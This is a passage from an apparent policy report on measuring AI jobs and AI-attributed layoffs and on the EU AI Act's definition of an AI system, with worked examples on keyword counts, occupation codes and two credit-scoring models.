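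Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, also uses clusters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives each cluster's share of American job advertisements, and the apparent speed of growth depends on the cluster chosen. Between 2013 and 2020, the share for the machine learning cluster grew fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the share for the "artificial intelligence" cluster grew tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%.

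In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) started from three core skills (machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing) rather than a full list written in advance. They scored every other skill by how often it appears in the same advertisements as the core ones. An advertisement's score is the average score of all the skills it requires.

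Suppose 200 advertisements list a programming library and 160 of them also list a core skill. The library scores 160/200, or 0.8. If 50,000 advertisements list spreadsheet skills and 500 of them also list a core skill, spreadsheet skills score 0.01. An advertisement that lists the library and spreadsheet skills scores the average, (0.8 + 0.01) / 2, or about 0.41. If it listed the library and nine office skills that each score 0.01, it would score about 0.09. A passing mention of AI in a long list of duties therefore gives an advertisement a low score, whereas a one-match rule would count that advertisement the same as one for a job entirely in machine learning.

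| Method | Data | What makes an AI job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | US vacancies, 2007 and 2010–2018 | One of 33 listed skills | Rapid growth after 2015 |
| *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* | US vacancies, 2013–2020 | A skill in a given cluster | Machine learning 0.1% to 0.5%; AI 0.03% to 0.3% |
| *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* | Australian vacancies, 2012–2019 | One of five core skills | 0.13% to 1.3% |
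| Babina and colleagues | 180 million US vacancies, and résumés | A high average score for appearing with core skills | More than sevenfold growth, 2010–2018 |

All four methods show strong growth in the 2010s, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice of words. The levels are much less reliable, since the share for the same country in the same year can be 0.3% or 0.5% depending on the method.

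The studies also differ in which employers they keep. Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues found in *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* that demand for these skills from 2010 to 2019 was highest in information, professional services and finance. Acemoglu and colleagues dropped information and professional services from their main analysis because they wanted to study firms that use AI, and those sectors contain most of the firms that sell it. Their main results therefore don't describe the AI industry itself.

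Such choices affect conclusions about employment. Acemoglu and colleagues found that workplaces whose tasks suited AI later hired fewer people. They measured this exposure mainly by the mix of occupations at each workplace, and used AI vacancies to check that exposed workplaces were adopting the technology. Babina and colleagues used résumés to measure how many AI staff firms had, and found that firms with more of them grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation in their measure was associated with an 18.1% rise in employment over eight years. Both findings can be true, since a workplace can be exposed to AI without employing any AI specialists, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the disagreement. Babina and colleagues also studied only publicly listed firms, which may respond differently from other firms.

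Both approaches assume that a firm adopting AI needs people with AI skills. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a firm can buy expertise from outside, in which case its vacancies understate its AI use. Babina and colleagues checked their results with an extended measure that includes outside AI software. The problem is larger today, because an insurer can give every claims handler an LLM by subscription without advertising for any specialists.

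### Adding "ChatGPT" to the list

The 33-skill list includes "AI chatbot" and "virtual agents", but nothing about LLMs or generative AI. A researcher who wants a current figure has to add terms, and the new terms can also pick up jobs that involve using AI but not building it. Employers rarely ask for experience with support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting data into classes, unless the job involves building or running models, but they ask for experience with ChatGPT in many kinds of jobs. O'Kane (2024), in a proposal for defining AI jobs, mentions both a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT for copy-editing and technical work on machine learning, and lists generative AI as one of several groups of skills that analysts could count.

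In a hypothetical set of 10,000 job advertisements, 40 are for people who build or train AI models. All 40 contain at least one term from an older list, such as "machine learning" or "neural networks". So do 20 advertisements for other jobs, including one for a recruiter who would hire machine learning engineers. Another 340, for marketing assistants, paralegals, teachers and estate agents, contain none of the older terms but do contain "ChatGPT" or "AI tools".

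| List | Minimum matches | AI jobs | Share of all advertisements | Model builders among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms | 1 | 60 | 0.6% | 40 |
| Old terms | 2 | 38 | 0.38% | 34 |
| Old terms plus "ChatGPT" and "AI tools" | 1 | 400 | 4.0% | 40 |
| Old terms plus "ChatGPT" and "AI tools" | 2 | 140 | 1.4% | 37 |

When one match is enough, adding the two new terms makes the count of "AI jobs" nearly seven times larger. The number of model builders stays at 40, so their share falls from two thirds to a tenth. Requiring two matches removes most of the teachers and paralegals, but it also removes three model builders whose employers wrote short advertisements.

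Keeping the old keyword list can also distort the count, because employers change their wording. Suppose the same 10,000 jobs are advertised again a year later, but 15 of the 40 employers looking for model builders now write only "post-training of LLMs". If one keyword match is enough to count a job, the old list matches 45 AI jobs instead of 60, and an economist using it would report a 25% fall, though only the wording had changed. This is definitional drift under a fixed definition, and it can push the count in either direction. Updating the list instead causes a series break.

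Real advertisements have changed in the same way. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) found that employers had shifted from terms related to machine learning towards terms related to AI. Demand had also spread to more occupations and industries and appeared to have accelerated in the latest year. All three findings would follow if employers in ordinary trades had begun to mention AI tools, or if they had begun to hire AI specialists. Distinguishing between these explanations requires counting the same advertisements with and without the generative AI terms and publishing both results. *By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025) examined AI skills in Lightcast postings from 2010 to 2024, and any series that long has to account for the change in vocabulary.

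Co-occurrence handles part of the problem. If "ChatGPT" appears mostly in advertisements for copywriters, it rarely appears with computer vision and gets a low score. Babina and colleagues' analysis stops in 2018, so it doesn't show how well this works on recent advertisements. The choice of core terms would also matter more now. The paper names three, but the slides for *AI, Firms, and Workers*, a 2024 talk by co-author Fedyk, list "AI" as a fourth. Adding it could do little harm when few advertisements outside the field used the word. Today it would raise the score of any skill that appears beside the phrase "AI tools", including copywriting.

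Newer studies use language models instead of word matching. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), which analysed more than 14 million Chinese advertisements, one employer asks for "Python and R for data analysis" and another asks for "relevant software". A keyword count finds three skills in the first advertisement and one in the second, though the jobs may be identical. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a research brief from Luxembourg, used language models to classify skills in 75 million advertisements from four countries between 2018 and 2023. It found rapid growth in AI skills from a low base, while social skills appeared in around 87% of advertisements.

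Software that recognizes paraphrases will miss fewer model builders. It still can't determine whether a paralegal who uses ChatGPT has an AI job, because that depends on the purpose of the count. A college planning evening classes would want to include the paralegal, but a regulator estimating how many people can train a frontier model would not. In *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, Lightcast's own analyst, Magrini (2025), writes that demand is difficult to track because AI changes how people do existing work as well as adding new skills, and because employers are still working out what they need.

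### Occupation codes

Government occupational statistics avoid the problem of fashionable words by sorting jobs into fixed categories. In the United States, these categories come from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains that every federal agency publishing occupational data for statistical purposes must use it. The SOC groups people mainly by the work they do. A statistician assigns each job a six-digit code based on its title and description of duties.

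The current edition, from 2018, has no code for AI developers. Depending on their duties, they fall mostly under one of three:

- 15-1252, software developers;
- 15-1221, computer and information research scientists;
- 15-2051, data scientists.

None of these codes is specific to AI. The first covers well over a million Americans, including engineers who train frontier models and developers of payroll systems and mobile games. A six-digit code can be narrow when an occupation is old and its duties are stable, as with pest control workers, who have their own code.

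The government revises the SOC about once a decade, and the last three editions are those of 2000, 2010 and 2018. This stability is useful because counts of software developers in 2019 and 2025 refer to the same category. But the current classification was finished before ChatGPT existed, and its replacement won't come into use until 2028. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* argues that the existing codes leave out emerging technology roles and so hinder workforce planning.

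The revision for 2028 has yet to produce a proposal on AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget published the first notice on 12 June 2024, inviting comments on possible changes until that August. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the government intended to keep the classification's principles, coding guidelines and major groups, and was open to new detailed occupations. It singled out care workers as a possible addition and emergency call handlers as a category to reconsider, but did not single out any AI occupation.

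The committee in charge was due to finish its recommendations in 2025 and publish them in a second notice, but the bureau's timetable still lists the date of that notice as "TBD". The final structure is due in 2027. An AI occupation could still be added, because the first notice also invited suggestions for new occupations and recommendations on science and technology groups. If none is added and the revision after this one takes another ten years, American occupational statistics will have no separate category for AI developers until the late 2030s.

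Even a new occupation code would need a boundary. "Develops or trains machine learning models" would include data scientists who predict a supermarket's milk sales, and people like that far outnumber the employees who train frontier models. The code would at least separate both groups from the paralegal who uses a chatbot, because the SOC classifies jobs by duties rather than by tools, as a keyword count does.

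### Layoffs blamed on AI

Counting jobs lost to AI raises the same difficulty, with a stronger motive for mislabelling. Usually only the employer is in a position to decide whether AI caused a layoff.

In March 2025, New York's labour department added a checkbox to the form employers use to give advance notice of large layoffs, as the federal and state WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) laws require. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts, and then name the technology. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May 2026 that more than 160 companies had filed notices since the change and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

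The checkbox's wording covers far more than AI. A warehouse that replaced packers with a conveyor belt would have to tick the box, so it should overcount AI layoffs, but none of the 160 companies ticked it. If each had even a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%. Either automation is almost never a factor in New York's mass layoffs, or employers aren't reporting it.

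There are good reasons to suspect the second. The state never amended the statute to match the form, and the *National Law Review* article points out that employers may therefore wonder whether they have to answer, what "automation" means, and whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory, so even employment lawyers describe it differently. A company that ticks it also gains nothing and invites questions from unions and journalists.

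Many layoffs are never reported on the form. New York's mass layoff rule applies when an employer dismisses at least 25 full-time staff who make up a third of a site, or at least 250 regardless of the site's size. An insurer that replaced 200 of 1,000 claims clerks in one office would meet neither test. Nor would an employer that stopped hiring and let the number of clerks fall as people left. Missing these hiring slowdowns may be the more serious problem. The economist Liya Palagashvili testified at a Senate hearing in July 2026 that the data on young workers in fields exposed to AI fit slower hiring better than layoffs (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026).

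The best-known private tally gives a very different result. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, about 21% of the total, up from 54,694, or 5%, in the same months of 2025. The firm has attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023.

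Employers blamed AI for 1,265 job cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, and one announcement may explain much of the increase. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company based in Ohio, said in November that it would cut its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one of its reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts that month's cuts at 16,807 in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, against 2,304 and 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts are Procter & Gamble's, November's "AI layoffs" come mainly from one four-year plan with several causes.

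The rise over the year is also hard to interpret. Total announced cuts fell by 41% between 2025 and 2026, while those blamed on AI rose by 160%. AI may have displaced more people, or employers may have started to say "AI" where they used to say "restructuring". Companies have a reason to do so, because investors like to hear that new technology has reduced the need for staff. *Human Resources Director* cautions that the tally records stated reasons, that announced cuts don't always happen, and that labour market data do not yet show AI replacing workers at scale.

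The 21% is a national share of jobs based on public announcements, while New York's zero is a share of companies in one state based on official forms. A few very large employers could account for most of the AI cuts without filing in New York. Still, the size of the gap suggests that employers explain cuts differently in public announcements than on official forms. The tally is better evidence of how companies explain their cuts than of how many people AI has put out of work, and the New York form has so far provided no evidence of either.

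Legislators are trying to get better answers, and each measure uses a different test of causation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes new laws in California and Connecticut and a federal bill by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley. The law firm Littler's summary, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, notes that California left the act's thresholds and penalties unchanged. A separate New York bill would replace the checkbox approach with annual figures, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

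| Measure | What employers must report | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Whether workforce cuts are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California, SB 951 | Mass layoffs, relocations or terminations caused by AI or other automated technology | Signed on 30 September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Staff displaced, hours cut, posts left unfilled and jobs created because of AI | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026 |
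| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, at companies and federal agencies | Versions introduced in both houses of Congress; not enacted |
| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026; not enacted |

The New York bill has the most useful reporting requirement, because it covers posts that employers chose not to refill. Publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report every year, even if they had dismissed no one. The reports would still depend on employers' judgement of what happened "because of AI". A firm that adopts an LLM, loses a big customer and shrinks by 30 people has no obvious way to divide the 30 between the two causes.

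Connecticut and the PREPARE Act require only that AI be connected to a layoff or a factor in it, which should produce higher numbers than California's requirement that AI caused the layoff. Adding the states' figures together would mix counts made under loose and strict tests. At the Senate hearing, Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, urged the committee to set standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples".

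### Finding the staff of frontier developers

As published, none of these series isolates the people who work at frontier developers. A keyword count groups them with everyone else who mentions machine learning, and an occupation code groups them with software developers. Acemoglu and colleagues excluded the sector that frontier developers belong to. Babina and colleagues included it but matched their data to listed companies, and OpenAI was not listed in 2018. Google DeepMind's predecessor was owned by Alphabet, which was listed, so its researchers would be counted only as part of that much larger company's total.

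The raw data are more promising, because many advertisements and most résumés name the employer. Someone with a list of frontier developers could find their vacancies without using keywords. The list would have to come from outside the labour data, for example from a licensing law or a register of large training runs. Vacancies would also be a poor guide to headcount, because one advertisement can fill ten posts or none, and a company can acquire a whole research team by buying another firm.

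Résumés cover existing staff and people who joined through an acquisition. Babina and colleagues used a collection of job histories for 535 million people worldwide, which covered 64% of full-time American employment in 2018. They searched each person's job title, job description, publications, patents and awards for AI terms. The same data could give a rough count of researchers at a particular AI developer, but would miss people without a public profile, and staff on confidential projects have a reason not to describe their work.

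The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme links workers to their employers and wages but, as Babina and colleagues note, not to their occupations. A statistician with access to the data could count an AI developer's employees but could not tell how many of them train models.

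## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

Unlike a manager who misunderstands a survey question about AI, a company that wrongly decides its software isn't AI under the EU's AI Act can face a large penalty. The maximum fine is 7% of annual worldwide turnover for practices the Act prohibits and 3% for breaches of its rules on high-risk systems, according to Data Protection Report, a legal blog. Both sets of rules apply only to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines. General-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind chatbots, have separate rules.

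### From a list of techniques to inference

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, published in April 2021, defined AI by technique. Software counted as AI if its developers had used a method listed in Annex I and it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can veto but don't negotiate line by line.

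The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, wanted a narrower definition. According to *What's in a name?* (Renda and Engler, 2023), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, the text that emerged under the French and Czech presidencies covered systems that "infer" the best way to complete a task, rather than follow step-by-step rules, and that have "elements of autonomy". One could read this definition as limited to machine learning and similar methods. Parliament was leaning towards a broad definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

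Renda and Engler wanted the broad definition. They argue that a person refused a loan can't see inside an undisclosed algorithm, whether it is a neural network or a simple formula, and researchers have documented racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s. They also expected a narrow definition to change what developers build. A firm might choose a less accurate method to stay outside the law, or train a model and then rewrite it as step-by-step code. Many products combine machine learning with expert systems, so under a narrow definition a firm might have to assess only part of a product. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in Berlin, made a similar case in *Wired* in 2022, warning that narrower drafts would exempt some intelligent systems from oversight.

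The usual objection to a broad definition was that it would regulate too much. Renda and Engler replied that the Act would impose no duties for most AI systems, since the Commission expected fewer than 10% to count as high-risk. They proposed that a new AI Office work with sectoral regulators to specify which techniques are risky in which settings, much as O'Shaughnessy proposed for American agencies.

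The version adopted in 2024 closely follows the OECD's revised definition and has no list of techniques. It keeps the word "infers" but replaces "elements of autonomy" with "varying levels of autonomy", so a system needs very little autonomy to qualify. Machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches have moved to recital 12, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but creates no duties. The recital describes them as techniques that enable inference and doesn't mention statistical approaches.

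Dropping the annex also removed the Commission's power to update the list, because only new legislation can change a recital. The Act instead requires the Commission to publish non-binding guidelines on the definition.

### Seven elements

The definition in Article 3(1) took effect on 2 February 2025. A few days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which divide the definition into seven elements.

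| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | Almost nothing |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Produces an output that no person controls or specifies exactly | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| May adapt after deployment | Learning while in use is optional | Nothing |
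| Explicit or implicit objectives | Developers encode a goal, or one arises from the training data | Almost nothing |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods | Most ordinary software |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad categories of output | Very little |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, digital spaces or data flows | Very little |

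Whether a system meets the definition depends almost entirely on inference. The Commission applies the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" mainly to the period when developers are building the system. A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system because its rules came from data, even if it learns nothing more once it is in use.

This reading addresses one of Renda and Engler's worries. If a developer converts a trained model into step-by-step code, the steps still come from the model, and recital 12 exempts only rules "defined solely by natural persons". A regulator would still need the development records to prove where the steps came from, because the finished code may look like any other program.

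### What the Commission leaves out

Under recital 12, inference must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission lists several groups of systems that do not meet this requirement or that infer only "in a narrow manner".

Basic data processing is the easiest of the excluded groups to accept. It includes a database query that finds everyone who bought a product last month, a spreadsheet without AI features, and a dashboard that charts sales but doesn't recommend what to promote. Excluding them would have answered the objection about spreadsheet formulas that New York City's task force faced.

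The exclusion of simple prediction systems is less convincing. The Commission's examples include forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and using a mean to predict how many items a shop will sell. It accepts that such systems may technically use machine learning, but it excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this means that a neural network that forecasts no better than an average is not AI until its developers improve it. A system could therefore fall outside the law because it performs poorly, like the self-driving car in Schuett's example.

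The Commission also excludes systems for improving mathematical optimisation from the definition. One example is a physics-based weather forecast that uses machine learning to replace slow calculations of cloud behaviour. Another is software that predicts network traffic so that a satellite operator can allocate bandwidth and power. The Commission reasons that machine learning only makes these systems more efficient and doesn't adjust their "decision making models in an intelligent way". It adds that a system may be basic if it has been used "in consolidated manner for many years".

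In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, calls this last reason bizarre because a system's age should be irrelevant. Data Protection Report suggests the rationale may be that the Act addresses new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. But an old method can still treat people unfairly, as the biased programs of the 1970s did. The age test also builds definitional drift into the guidelines, because every technique gets older and systems could gradually drop out of the law without anyone amending it.

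### Rules written by people

Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, but includes systems that reason from "encoded knowledge", which people also write. Data Protection Report finds that the guidelines repeat and magnify this contradiction.

The Commission's guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, though specialists supplied all their rules. They exclude "classical heuristics", which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long, such as a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks several moves ahead and assumes the opponent always chooses the best reply. But minimax is a search method, and the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make something AI. They also mention sorting and searching as ways AI systems reason, but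 exclude databases that sort and filter.

Asking whether a program reaches conclusions that nobody wrote down only partly reconciles these passages. That test separates an expert system, which may combine 300 rules into a diagnosis that nobody who wrote them had in mind, from a payroll program, which carries out a fixed calculation. But it would also count the chess program as AI, since its programmers didn't choose its moves, and the Commission says it isn't. Data Protection Report uses the examples to draw a different line, with basic rules outside the definition and complex rules inside it, but the guidelines don't include a measure of complexity.

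The uncertainty matters most for government software. Suppose a welfare office uses a program with 40 hand-written conditions to decide who receives housing support. If the program counts as only executing rules, it isn't AI under the Act, so the Act doesn't protect claimants it wrongly rejects. If it counts as an expert system, it falls under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include deciding eligibility for essential public benefits.

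### The dispute over logistic regression

The most contested passage concerns logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A computer chooses the weights that best fit past cases. According to Data Protection Report, regression is common in consumer credit scoring and in underwriting life and health insurance.

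Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself, or only the systems that speed up and approximate methods like it. The next sentence favours excluding regression itself, because it says that "those models" can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing.

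*AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector, especially banks, had requested. Data Protection Report said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful" because many credit and insurance systems would fall outside the Act. It also warned that regulators and courts might not follow the Commission's guidelines.

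ICCL argues that logistic regression is an AI technique under the Act. It reads the exclusion in paragraph 42 as limited to mathematical optimisation, because the paragraph appears under that heading. Paragraph 45 distinguishes improving how a system runs from adjusting its decision-making model, and ICCL says that using regression to decide who gets public benefits involves adjusting the model, so the Act covers such a system. It adds that recital 12 requires only one of learning, reasoning or modelling.

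The argument from the recital is the strongest of these. Logistic regression meets the recital's test on two counts, because it learns its weights from data and produces a model. It also fits the Commission's description of supervised learning. The guidelines give spam filters and fraud detection as examples, and developers have long built both with logistic regression. The argument from paragraph 45 is weaker, because a scoring formula with fixed weights adjusts nothing once it is in use.

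The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But member states must take the guidelines into account when they set penalties, so a bank that relied on paragraph 42 in good faith would have an argument against a heavy fine, even if a court later rejected its reading.

### Two credit-scoring tools

Suppose two lenders each use three facts about an applicant: missed payments in the past two years, the share of income spent on debt, and years in the current job. Both refuse anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. An applicant has missed two payments, spends 40% of income on debt and has been in the same job for five years.

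The first lender uses logistic regression with these weights:

- score = −4 + (0.8 × missed payments) + (4 × debt share) − (0.1 × years in job)
- score = −4 + 1.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = −1.3
- risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^1.3) = 21%

The second lender uses boosted decision trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The training program builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Real tools often have hundreds of trees, but three are enough here:

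- starting value: −1.9
- more than one missed payment? Yes: +0.5
- more than 35% of income spent on debt? Yes: +0.3
- more than three years in the job? Yes: −0.2
- score = −1.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −1.3, which again gives a risk of 21%

Both lenders refuse the loan, and in this example their tools agree on every other applicant too. How the law treats the tools depends on how one reads the guidelines.

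| Reading | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Regression is outside only when it serves to improve optimisation (ICCL) | AI system, high-risk | AI system, high-risk |
| Regression is outside wherever a firm uses it (Bertuzzi's report) | Not an AI system | AI system, high-risk |
| Regression is a "basic statistical learning rule", and the performance test applies literally | Not an AI system | Not an AI system, because regression performs equally well |

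The Commission probably didn't intend the last reading, since its examples of basic rules are averages and similar baselines. But the guidelines don't define the limits of a basic rule, so a lender's lawyer could argue for that reading.

If the Act's definition excludes regression wherever a firm uses it, two people with the same finances who are both refused loans have different rights depending on their lender's model. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and only the customer whose lender uses a tree-based model could invoke it. That lender could also escape its duties by switching to regression, which is the incentive Renda and Engler warned about.

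One argument for treating the tools differently is that an auditor can read the regression's three weights in a minute and see that each extra missed payment raises the score by 0.8, but can't do the same with 500 trees. Readable weights help only if someone outside the bank can see them, though. The argument also supports lighter paperwork for regression better than it supports an exemption, which removes the Act's duty to document the tool.

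### High-risk uses

The Commission says that the "vast majority" of AI systems, as Article 3(1) defines them, will face no requirements under the Act. Apart from the prohibited practices and some transparency rules, most duties apply to high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, toy or vehicle, that needs independent safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. (This Annex I is unrelated to the 2021 list of techniques.) It can also qualify if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III.

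Annex III adds a use-based definition to the one in Article 3(1). It covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and point 5(b) names systems that assess people's creditworthiness. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on high-risk uses. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the draft confirms that scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages are covered, whether the lender or an outside supplier provides them.

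The same bank will have many models that are not high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) notes that checks for money laundering usually fall outside point 5(b), because they don't assess creditworthiness. Systems that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against its loans to individuals usually fall outside it too, unless the bank also uses them to score those people. The same boosted-tree model could therefore be subject to the high-risk duties in the lending department but not in the department that reports to the banking supervisor.

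A listed use is also exempt if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The credit tools could hardly qualify, since the lenders refuse loans based on the score, and the Act doesn't exempt systems that profile individuals on this ground.

A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, so a regulator can find the system and dispute that reasoning. But a provider that decides its software isn't an AI system under Article 3(1) doesn't have to register anything, so if it is wrong, a regulator may learn of the system only through a complaint.

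Data Protection Report advises companies to check first whether a use is on the high-risk list, and to consider the definition only if it is, so they don't have to classify every formula they own. Paragraph 42 therefore matters for credit scoring and insurance pricing, where whether a method counts as AI determines whether any of the high-risk duties apply. A supermarket doesn't need to know whether a regression that forecasts its milk sales is AI.

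The most capable systems clearly meet Article 3(1) but, as under section 238(g), they share the category with spam filters. The high-risk list doesn't single them out either, because it depends on the purpose the provider states in a system's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that sells a frontier model as a general office assistant has not stated a listed purpose, so it could have lighter duties for that system than the provider of a credit score with three inputs. The model itself falls under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act also doesn't cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, so Article 3(1) does not help regulators see what developers are still testing.

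### Courts, guidelines and the digital omnibus

Two Bulgarian cases have brought the Act before the Court of Justice. The first, Yettel Bulgaria, began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees is automated decision-making under Article 86. If the program only multiplies usage by a tariff, it follows rules written by people, so recital 12 should exclude it from the definition of an AI system. Telephone billing also isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

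The other case concerns software that a court-appointed expert used for calculations. EU Law Radar lists ten questions from the Bulgarian court, including whether the software is a high-risk system and whether anyone can invoke the Act in proceedings that began before it applied. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that both cases were still undecided and that neither could yet succeed under Article 86. The Court could therefore resolve both cases without interpreting Article 3(1).

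The Commission says its guidelines are designed to "evolve over time", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025). It formally adopted them on 29 July 2025, nearly six months after publication, without changing the passages that ICCL had criticised. The draft guidance on high-risk uses also discusses the definition, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026.

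The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), part of the EU's simplification package and signed on 8 July, leaves the definition in Article 3(1) and the list of uses in Annex III unchanged. It postpones the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

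| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus narrows the product route. A component used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The omnibus also adds prohibitions, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent.

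A list of techniques has returned in a new Annex XIV. It has codes for expert systems, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents, and the Commission can amend it by delegated act. The list is used only to specify which systems an independent assessment body is competent to check, not to determine what counts as AI.

The delay also permanently exempts more systems, because the high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply, but private lenders have no such deadline. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market in time can keep selling identical units later. Both credit tools could therefore launch in November 2027 and run for years without high-risk duties,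 even if everyone agreed that they were AI. Lenders usually refit their models as borrowers' behaviour changes, and the omnibus doesn't specify whether new weights in the same formula count as a significant design change.

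## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

Under the EU's AI Act, the status of a hiring tool depends on whether it is AI and whether its purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. Under New York City's Local Law 144, it also depends on how much weight an employer gives to the tool's output, so two employers can use the same tool and only one may have duties under the law. Each employer works out for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell the city what it concluded.

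The city council passed the law in late 2021, after the task force on the city's own algorithms had stalled over definitions. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

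The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires only that the employer publish the figures.

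### "Substantially assist or replace"

Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* gives the full statutory definition of a covered tool. The tool must be based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about employment.

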